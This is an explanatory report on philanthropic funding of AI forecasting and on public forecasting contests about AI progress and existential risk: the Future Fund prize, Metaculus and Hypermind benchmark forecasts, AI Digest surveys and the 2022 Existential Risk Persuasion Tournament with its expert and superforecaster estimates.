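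Entrants who did not reach a threshold could win smaller prizes. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on one of the questions, and the same for a standard critique of the fund's position. It also promised $50,000 each to the three most informative entries and $15,000 each to between three and ten others. If nobody won a larger prize, it would pay at least $195,000.

Unlike a forecasting tournament, the contest rewarded persuasion and did not test accuracy. No outcome could determine who had won by the 23 December deadline. The starting probabilities were the personal views of Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, and he said he would be roughly willing to bet either way at those odds. The fund itself would decide whether an entry had changed those views, and entrants could not appeal.

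Entrants had reason to distrust the judges, who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that AI risk was serious. To address this, the fund had Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that superforecasters had proved their skill only on shorter-term questions, but wanted them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

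The panel could recommend smaller prizes that the fund had failed to award. If it thought the fund had wrongly withheld one of the largest prizes, the entrant would receive $200,000 or more, with at most one such award for each of the three claims. The panel could therefore check the fund's judgment, but only on entries that readers had nominated or voted up on forums where concern about AI risk was common, so an unpopular argument might never reach it.

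FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, seven weeks into the contest and six weeks before the deadline. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying it was very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize. People had already done substantial work. For example, an entry that T. D. Pilditch posted on 1 November, listed on EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), has an estimated reading time of 47 minutes.

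Projects that the fund had promised grants faced the same problem. In *Question just to double-check*, a forum discussion after the collapse, one commenter thought many of these projects deserved any remaining money at least as much as the prize entrants did. Another argued that the prize was still worth judging because large funders needed to hear that the risk was well above 35%. A reply cited an earlier survey in which four Open Philanthropy employees put the chance of AI drastically reducing the value of the future at 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Since estimates varied that much within one organisation, an argument that changed Beckstead's estimate might not have changed a colleague's.

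Beckstead encouraged entrants to save their work for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. That contest drew 135 submissions and offered a top prize of $50,000, compared with the $1.5 million the Future Fund had promised.

### Size, speed and fragility

Open Philanthropy usually made larger grants. The median of its 21 forecasting awards counted earlier is $500,000, compared with about $320,000 for the SFF grants in the table and $67,500 for the eight LTFF grants with known sums. The whole LTFF spent $1.4 million in 2020, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), less than Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Tetlock and his colleagues. A small fund could start a project such as Metaculus or Foretold but could not keep paying a team for several years.

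The LTFF funded Metaculus before Open Philanthropy did, and it could decide quickly. In 2019 it accepted applications for a total of about six weeks, and by mid-2021 it accepted them at any time. But Open Philanthropy could be quick too. Its first grant to Tetlock came about three months after the Twitter posts that prompted it.

The LTFF was willing to pay individuals with little institutional backing, including for food and rent, while Open Philanthropy's forecasting money mostly went to universities, companies and non-profits. The LTFF's approach let people test ideas before they had an organisation, but its checks were less thorough. Habryka recommended Jacob L.'s grant without assessing it in detail, relying on two other funders that had already looked into the project.

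The smaller funders also depended on a few rich donors, and often on each other. Between 2021 and 2023, the SFF recommended $2.8 million in grants from Tallinn to the LTFF. Open Philanthropy offered to match donations to the LTFF up to $3.5 million, and donors reached that limit in December 2023, according to *EA Funds organisational update*. The extreme case was FTX, whose failure ended a major funder within nine months of its launch and left it unable to keep its promises.

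The LTFF closed in 2026, the same year as Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* says the LTFF no longer accepts applications or donations. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, began in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* lists forecasting among the fields the new fund will support. The fund's grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. That is enough for a researcher or a small tool, but a tournament with the XPT's $572,000 budget would again need a second donor.

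## Public forecasting contests on AI progress

Grants from these funders supported three public contests on AI progress: a tournament on Metaculus, a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind, and a yearly survey by Sage. The grants went either to the contest itself or to the organisation that ran it. Many of the questions had deadlines within a few years, and enough have resolved to show where forecasters underestimated or overestimated the pace of progress.

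### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can post forecasts on Metaculus. Forecasters give a probability for yes/no questions and a full distribution for questions about a number or a date. On newer questions, the distribution can include the chance that the answer falls outside the range shown. The site combines these forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus has also published a "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes, much as the Good Judgment Project's formula did.

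In 2023 an outside analysis described Metaculus's accuracy on yes/no questions about AI as near chance. Three Metaculus employees responded with scores, where lower is better, for all the AI questions that had resolved by then.

| | 64 yes/no questions | 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.250 | 0.172 |

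The first column gives Brier scores. The second gives the average Brier score after splitting each numerical question into a long series of yes/no questions ("will the value be at most *x*?"). "Knowing nothing" means spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

A score of 0.207 can reflect uncertain questions rather than poor forecasting. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance expects to score 0.21 on it, so very uncertain questions produce high scores even for good forecasters. The employees simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts, and it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is good evidence that the real crowd was not guessing, but 64 questions are too few to show that it was well calibrated. The employees also warned that a good record across all AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular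 one, such as the date of human-level AI.

### The AI progress tournament

The tournament that grew out of Open Philanthropy's 2019 contract offered prize money and had 111 questions, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Hypermind ran the same questions in parallel. Open Philanthropy's Javier Prieto reviewed the 69 Metaculus questions that had resolved by June 2023.

If a crowd is unbiased, the true answers fall evenly across its predicted distributions, with a tenth of them in the lowest tenth, and so on. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that they did when he pooled all the questions. But the pooled result hid errors in opposite directions:

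| Kind of question | Example | Forecasts of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a standard test of AI systems | Too slow |
| Computing power | Calculations per dollar on the best chips | Too fast |
| Research output | New papers in a branch of machine learning | Too fast |
| Economics | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too fast, but consistent with no bias |

One interpretation is that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while its wider effects lagged behind. Prieto doubted that the evidence could support this. The computing questions included the total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and little AI. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT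 and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about the boom that followed.

The crowd's accuracy was modest. About 70% of its final forecasts scored better than an even spread of probability over the possible answers. Its average logarithmic score was 0.701 (higher is better), compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. When the crowd was too optimistic about progress, it was usually far too optimistic, with the true value landing in the bottom tenth of the predicted distribution more often than anywhere between there and the median.

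An earlier, less public round in late 2019 and early 2020 had gone better, with an average score of 1.766 on 11 numerical questions. Its forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Their expertise may explain the higher score, but the questions may also have been easier, and 11 questions are too few to tell.

### The AGI-date questions

The best-known AI forecasts on Metaculus come from two questions outside the tournament. One is "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" The other has the same wording without "weakly". At least 1,800 forecasters have answered each question.

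Between early 2020 and 2023, the Metaculus median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved about 25 years earlier, to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The question was still open after that month, so the 2023 median was too early. Sometime between mid-May and October 2026, the median was 3 September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029.

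The median forecast date for general AI moved later by almost three years and then earlier by about two and a half. Longterm Wiki reproduces a reading of mid-2030 from when OpenAI's o3 was among the leading models. The median had moved to April 2033 by 26 February 2026 and to September 2032 by 15 March. The reading from later in 2026 was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

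These dates depend heavily on the questions' criteria. For the general AI question, a single system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges cannot tell it from a person), show robotic skills, and do well on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the date even if AI systems had overtaken people at mathematics or programming. A system that met all the criteria might also still be unable to work independently enough to replace human workers.

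Metaculus also has questions related to these two. In the same 2026 reading, the median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28 months, with a range from 8 months to almost 10 years. In a series about the world five years after AGI arrives, forecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by then and a median of 39.7% for the share of the US population in work. Far fewer people answered these questions, with 168 forecasting extinction and 28 forecasting employment. In contrast, 755 forecast the best 2026 score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, a question that would resolve within the year.

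### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind to forecast the best scores AI would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years. Steinhardt has said that Open Philanthropy paid for the forecasts, probably by paying Hypermind directly. The money may have come from the $147,180 contract recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting*. That contract is separate from Hypermind's contract for the tournament with Metaculus.

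The results for June 2022 are now history, but they are an early and well-documented case of a crowd underestimating AI:

| Benchmark | Content | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
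| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters had not expected it to pass 50% until 2025. Progress was slower than forecast only on the image benchmark, which measures robustness against attack. Steinhardt found this combination somewhat worrying, because it suggested that AI capabilities were advancing faster than AI safety.

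The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% result from its Minerva model on 30 June, the last eligible day. If Google had published it a day later, the best eligible score would have been about 7% and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic, but Minerva's result would have been just as surprising.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were bad at the task. With 60 to 70 participants per benchmark, the average payout was only about $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how widely people could spread their probabilities, so some intervals may have been too narrow. But he had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit. The 50.3% already achieved was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so AI had passed Samotsvety's median for 2026 four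 years early.

He concluded that progress had been surprising, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the crowd. A year earlier, he himself had been startled by the crowd's forecast that MATH scores would pass 50% by 2025. He had no recorded predictions from other researchers to test that suspicion. He registered his own forecasts for the next round.

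By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several sets of forecasts made the previous summer with these scores. His own were close, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's range included the MATH result, but the MMLU result was again far above its whole distribution.

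Hypermind's forecasters had less excuse the second time, because they had an extra month and Steinhardt had already written publicly that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low. He wrote that combining two existing advances would give about 74%. One participant thought Hypermind's traders knew less about AI, and that seeing the current score plotted beside the question might have drawn uninformed forecasters towards it. These two benchmarks show that a crowd's accuracy on AI can depend on where its members come from and how they enter their forecasts, but they are too few to rank the sites reliably.

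### A complaint from inside the field

In early 2024, a forecaster named Eli commented on Tereick's announcement of Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme, writing that AI tournaments with large prizes "historically have been meh". This was apparently Eli Lifland, who was affiliated with Sage and Samotsvety and later worked on Sage's AI survey. Eli's example was the Metaculus tournament, which had attracted few forecasters and, Eli guessed, had significantly improved almost no important decisions. Eli thought future tournaments might do better because AI had become more capable and there was more worth predicting.

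The turnout figures support the first part of the complaint. Between 25 and 100 people answered each question that Prieto reviewed. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* reports a 15th-place finish on the tournament's leaderboard but calls it "not great relative to the number of predictors per question". However, Prieto found no relationship between the number of forecasters on a question and their accuracy, and he thought that forecasters beyond the first 25 or so probably added little. Low turnout was therefore better evidence of weak interest than of bad forecasts.

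Metaculus has defended its accuracy more fully than its influence. Its 2023 analysis came before Eli's complaint and did not cover decisions. In the 2024 discussion, a Metaculus employee questioned why forecasting organisations should need commercial clients to reduce existential risk, but did not respond to the criticism of the tournament. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, which a Metaculus product manager wrote in a personal capacity, comes closest to an answer about decisions. It argues that probabilities help policymakers identify the main uncertainties about AI and see who predicts its progress well. This argument gives a reason to expect forecasts to be useful, but does not identify a decision that the tournament changed.

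The complaint is also relevant to the platform grants, which were much larger than the tournament contract. Tereick agreed that Metaculus was mostly a platform, but pointed out that it also ran tournaments for outside funders and had a service staffed by professional forecasters. By 2026 it offered private versions of the site, a section called Labor Hub, and contests for AI bots, which *AI forecasting in 2026* describes. Because the grants supported the site as a whole, it is hard to tell which of these they paid for.

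### The AI Digest surveys

AI Digest, a project of Sage, worked with the AI Futures Project to run a simpler contest, a survey in which people forecast a short list of AI indicators for the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, more than four times as many as the busiest Metaculus tournament question that Prieto reviewed. A public leaderboard ranked the respondents.

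AI Digest recruited mainly through Twitter and its own newsletter, so the respondents were far from representative of experts. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of them had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A group with these views was more likely than most to overestimate progress.

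| Indicator | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Somewhat too fast |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
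| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Far too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Too fast |

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but only because two errors offset each other. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high.

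Respondents forecasting scores on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, saw a starting score of 35%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) acknowledges that this was too low, because the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny.

An outdated starting figure also explains part of the revenue miss. The $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI later put the combined total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have brought revenue to about $22 billion from the corrected figure, still more than $8 billion too low. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents were also most overconfident on this question. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the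 result, compared with 70% to 87% on the other questions.

The survey's revenue forecasts were too low, whereas forecasts of economic indicators in the earlier Metaculus tournament tended to be slightly too high, though that pattern was weak. The tournament's indicators were also different. They included the stock-market value of large technology companies, while the survey covered the sales of three young AI firms. Public concern barely rose in 2025, despite the growth in revenue. Some of the respondents who most overestimated public concern had expected job losses and safety fears to attract attention.

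The survey also included four questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. Respondents gave only a 30% chance of a "high" rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, partly because many doubted that models would be of much use to novices. Epoch AI counts that rating as having reached "high" too. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions are a very small sample.

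OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, which made these questions hard to resolve. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the weapons question would have to resolve as ambiguous because the new system tracked that risk differently. The question eventually resolved "yes" based on a judgment that a later model, GPT-5.2, met the old standard. The fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

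A year of accurate benchmark forecasts did little to settle the disagreement about when human-level AI would arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the benchmark results would "naively" suggest that its arrival was on track for 2030, which would fit the respondents' belief that it was close. However, respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast the results slightly better than those who expected it sooner, by a margin well within chance. Someone can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will replace workers.

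The 2026 edition closed to entries on 25 January 2026 and covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. For one new question, respondents forecast how quickly the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate would double over the year. Length is measured by how long a task takes a person. Traders in a Manifold prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*, have put the chance of a doubling time under four months at slightly better than even.

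The survey question on doubling time will resolve on figures for 31 December 2026, but one forecaster's separate predictions already suggest that some January forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast for the length of software tasks looked clearly too low by early March. A second prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, also seemed to have failed by the summer, but the author found that case more ambiguous on closer inspection.

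## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The public contests dealt mostly with events a few years away. In the XPT, which Tetlock's research team ran from June to October 2022, participants estimated how likely AI, nuclear war and other threats were to kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2100. The team also offered them money for persuading each other.

When Karger and Tetlock planned the tournament in 2021, they could find only a few small surveys and individual authors' estimates, such as Toby Ord's in *The Precipice*. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez, in the interview she and Harris published, that he and Tetlock wanted comparable figures from a large group of people who had all worked on the same questions.

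### Recruitment

The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked people to register by 13 May and answer questions about their views on existential risk. The team also contacted research labs, university departments and organisations working on these risks, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied.

Two analysts independently judged applicants' expertise from their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The tournament included more experts on AI than on climate change because more of the questions were about AI. Karger describes the participants as a "convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project and does not regard them as representative of experts in general.

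The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. FRI's full report divides the experts into 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with FRI swaps the totals for superforecasters and experts, but it also has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, more than the 80 that the swapped totals allow. Williams, in another write-up with FRI, gives the totals correctly.

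### Stages, questions and payment

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and both revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could debate each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

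Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words.

Participants had to answer questions about existential risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as AI spending. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. In the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The organisers asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey, not in the main tournament, because the funders worried that the discussion might spread dangerous information.

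Participants could earn money in three ways. The organisers set aside funds to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions beyond 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers rewarded the accuracy of these predictions, which is called intersubjective accuracy.

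On long-run questions, participants were rewarded for predicting other people's forecasts. The published medians mainly reflect participants' own beliefs, which Karger calls "unincentivised". Participants lost no money by giving a careless answer about extinction, although a careless explanation could lose them a prize.

### The risk estimates

These are the median forecasts for 2100. For a specific threat, the expert column covers only specialists in that field.

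| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed on asteroids and similar threats, so the experts did not give higher numbers for every risk. Karger points out that the historical record allows a reasonable estimate of these natural risks. The groups disagreed about risks that have no such record.

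The size of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups are furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points. But the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war was about seven times the superforecasters', nearly matching the eightfold gap for AI. The ratio matters more to someone weighing the expected harm from a disaster, while someone trying to keep total risk below a fixed level would care more about the difference in percentage points.

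The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 18% of their median for an AI catastrophe, and the experts' was 25%. This roughly suggests that the groups disagreed much more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity than about whether such a disaster would go on to kill almost everyone. The superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI, but they thought extinction from nuclear war was only about a fiftieth as likely as a nuclear catastrophe.

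| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The ratio between the two groups' estimates was smaller for later dates. On extinction, the experts' estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous.

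The superforecasters' estimates were low even compared with those of other experienced forecasters, so forecasting skill alone does not seem to explain them. Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for human extinction from AI by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median. The forecasting group Samotsvety also gave higher estimates of AI risk. A commenter on FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about the question for longer and knew more about the technology, but warned that the two groups had answered differently worded questions.

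### AI timelines and the arguments about danger

The groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster in 2060. The experts thought AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

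The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the economic consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this helps explain the gap on risk. Someone can expect very capable AI and still believe that regulation and slow adoption will spread its effects over decades.

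FRI's researchers summarised about a million words of argument over AI. The worried side expected rapid progress to continue, thought people would hand critical systems to AI because it was more efficient, and believed that work on making AI safe was falling behind. The sceptics expected progress to slow and regulators to step in, and doubted that AI would have any reason to harm people. Some of their arguments applied mainly to extinction. For example, they argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from finding and killing them.

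After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with 0.225% in their earlier forecasts of extinction caused by AI. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate, but notes that the wording had changed. That change may matter a great deal, because the new question covered extinction from any cause. The two groups' medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% and 6% in the main tournament, so supposing AGI by 2070 may have made little difference.

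Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among the different threats. They also divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most in that scenario to nuclear war and the second most to AI. These questions were about splitting a fixed budget, and an eightfold disagreement about extinction would matter more in deciding how big the budget should be.

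### Who gave the low estimates

People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Karger thinks many participants had a general view of how fragile the world is and applied it to each threat. The threats could also be linked, since advances in AI might make biological attacks or nuclear war more likely. Or some participants might be too pessimistic and others too optimistic, which Karger says the data cannot rule out. If a general outlook did shape the answers, the AI experts' estimates of 12% and 3% reflect more than their knowledge of AI.

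The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts.

If intersubjective accuracy predicts accuracy about the distant future, this is a reason to favour the lower numbers, but the evidence is limited. The top fifth of experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have had an advantage because they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

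### Few changed minds

The third stage was supposed to bring the groups together. On most questions it didn't, and the clearest exception is AI extinction by 2100:

| | Before any discussion | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, or from a factor of 12 to a factor of 8. All of the narrowing came from the experts lowering their estimates. The superforecasters' median also fell, despite months of contact with more worried specialists.

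The change is statistically significant by a conventional test if the forecasts are counted as independent, but they were not, because teammates read each other's arguments and everyone saw the same news. Karger thinks growing public attention to AI safety might have reassured some experts that summer, and he puts little weight on the result. Too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the 45 shorter-run questions for the organisers to measure any convergence.

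### Why the groups did not converge

Many participants blamed a lack of effort. In comments on FRI's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for feedback and no longer remembering the details well when it came. Another said that people had been working for months before the two groups met, and that the organisers no longer required anyone to post. Karger, who followed the debates as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing".

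If low effort were the main reason so few people changed their minds, the most active participants should have changed theirs the most, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that few of them did. This test is imperfect because active participants whose opponents stayed silent had little to respond to. Karger also points to a later FRI project on AI risk, in which people spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still barely converged.

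The format may have made it harder for participants to persuade each other. The groups debated in written comments on a website, with no calls and nobody to steer them towards the root of a disagreement. One participant remembered many conversations that had changed both people's minds, but none in a comment thread. Another felt no connection to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and thought three to five people would have worked better. Karger accepts that the structure may have been wrong for the purpose. All the teams went through the same four stages, so the tournament had no face-to-face group to compare them with.

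The same problem makes it hard to test whether team loyalty hardened people's views. A participant suggested that it had, because superforecasters and experts spent the second stage in separate teams. Mixing some teams from the start would have shown whether this separation mattered. The experts' median fell towards the superforecasters', which is weak evidence against the idea, since loyalty should have kept the experts from moving in that direction.

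There is better evidence that the two sides started from different assumptions. The organisers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found very similar median forecasts on the short-run questions. Facts available in 2022, or in the next couple of years, could therefore settle few of their disagreements. FRI's 2025 follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

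The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about what should count as evidence. Karger describes a type of exchange in which an expert would cite Ord's estimates and a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion and gave no reason to change a forecast. Reading more comments would not resolve this kind of disagreement.

The journal version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), adds a psychological explanation. It suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they ran less risk of an embarrassing score. Ideal reasoners who started from the same assumptions would instead treat each other's estimates as evidence and move closer together. The paper also reports that the participants most worried about AI made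 extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

The overestimates fit this explanation well. The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts supports it less strongly, because someone who expects AI progress to accelerate would also predict modest changes at first and huge ones later. Karger said in the interview that an exponential curve is hard to distinguish from a flat line near its beginning. The explanation also applies to both sides, so it gives no reason to prefer the sceptics' numbers.

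### Dropouts and selection

About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how opinions changed, because people who left could not update their forecasts, so the study may understate how much debate would have changed their views. He worries less about the headline medians. The final AI extinction figure includes 29 of the 32 AI experts, so it probably counts the last forecasts of some people who had already left.

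The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because people who study human extinction usually think the subject is worth studying. But the gap between the two groups' forecasts could reflect who chooses this career as well as what they learn in it.

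One commenter suggested that joining the tournament was a stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already did long tournaments as a hobby. The experts who joined and stayed might therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The commenter proposed recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison. If those who volunteered also gave high estimates, specialist knowledge would seem less important as an explanation for the experts' estimates.

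Karger has described selection in the opposite direction. The experts most alarmed about a risk may have been too busy working on it to join. Three superforecasters told him they declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers, which would have left those who took part slightly more worried than superforecasters in general. Both medians could therefore be too low or too high, and Karger warns against assuming the truth lies between them.

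### Percentages and odds

The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, mostly college graduates in Britain and the United States. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. Both estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The organisers then asked the same people again, but requested answers in the form "1 in *x*". They also gave eight to ten examples of unlikely events with their odds, such as the roughly 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. The new median was 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, 600,000 times lower than before, and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, 750,000 times lower.

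The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it does not show which change caused the fall. One forum reader argued that people associate percentages with everyday chances between 5% and 95%, and odds with lotteries. Another thought that a list full of tiny probabilities would lower answers in any format. FRI's next experiment somewhat supports the second view. When the organisers removed the rarest examples, several people just chose the lowest number left on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, without having a particular number in mind.

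Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then about 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning deaths. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. But there are no records for human extinction as there are for sting deaths, so nobody can check whether the lower extinction estimates were better or worse than the originals.

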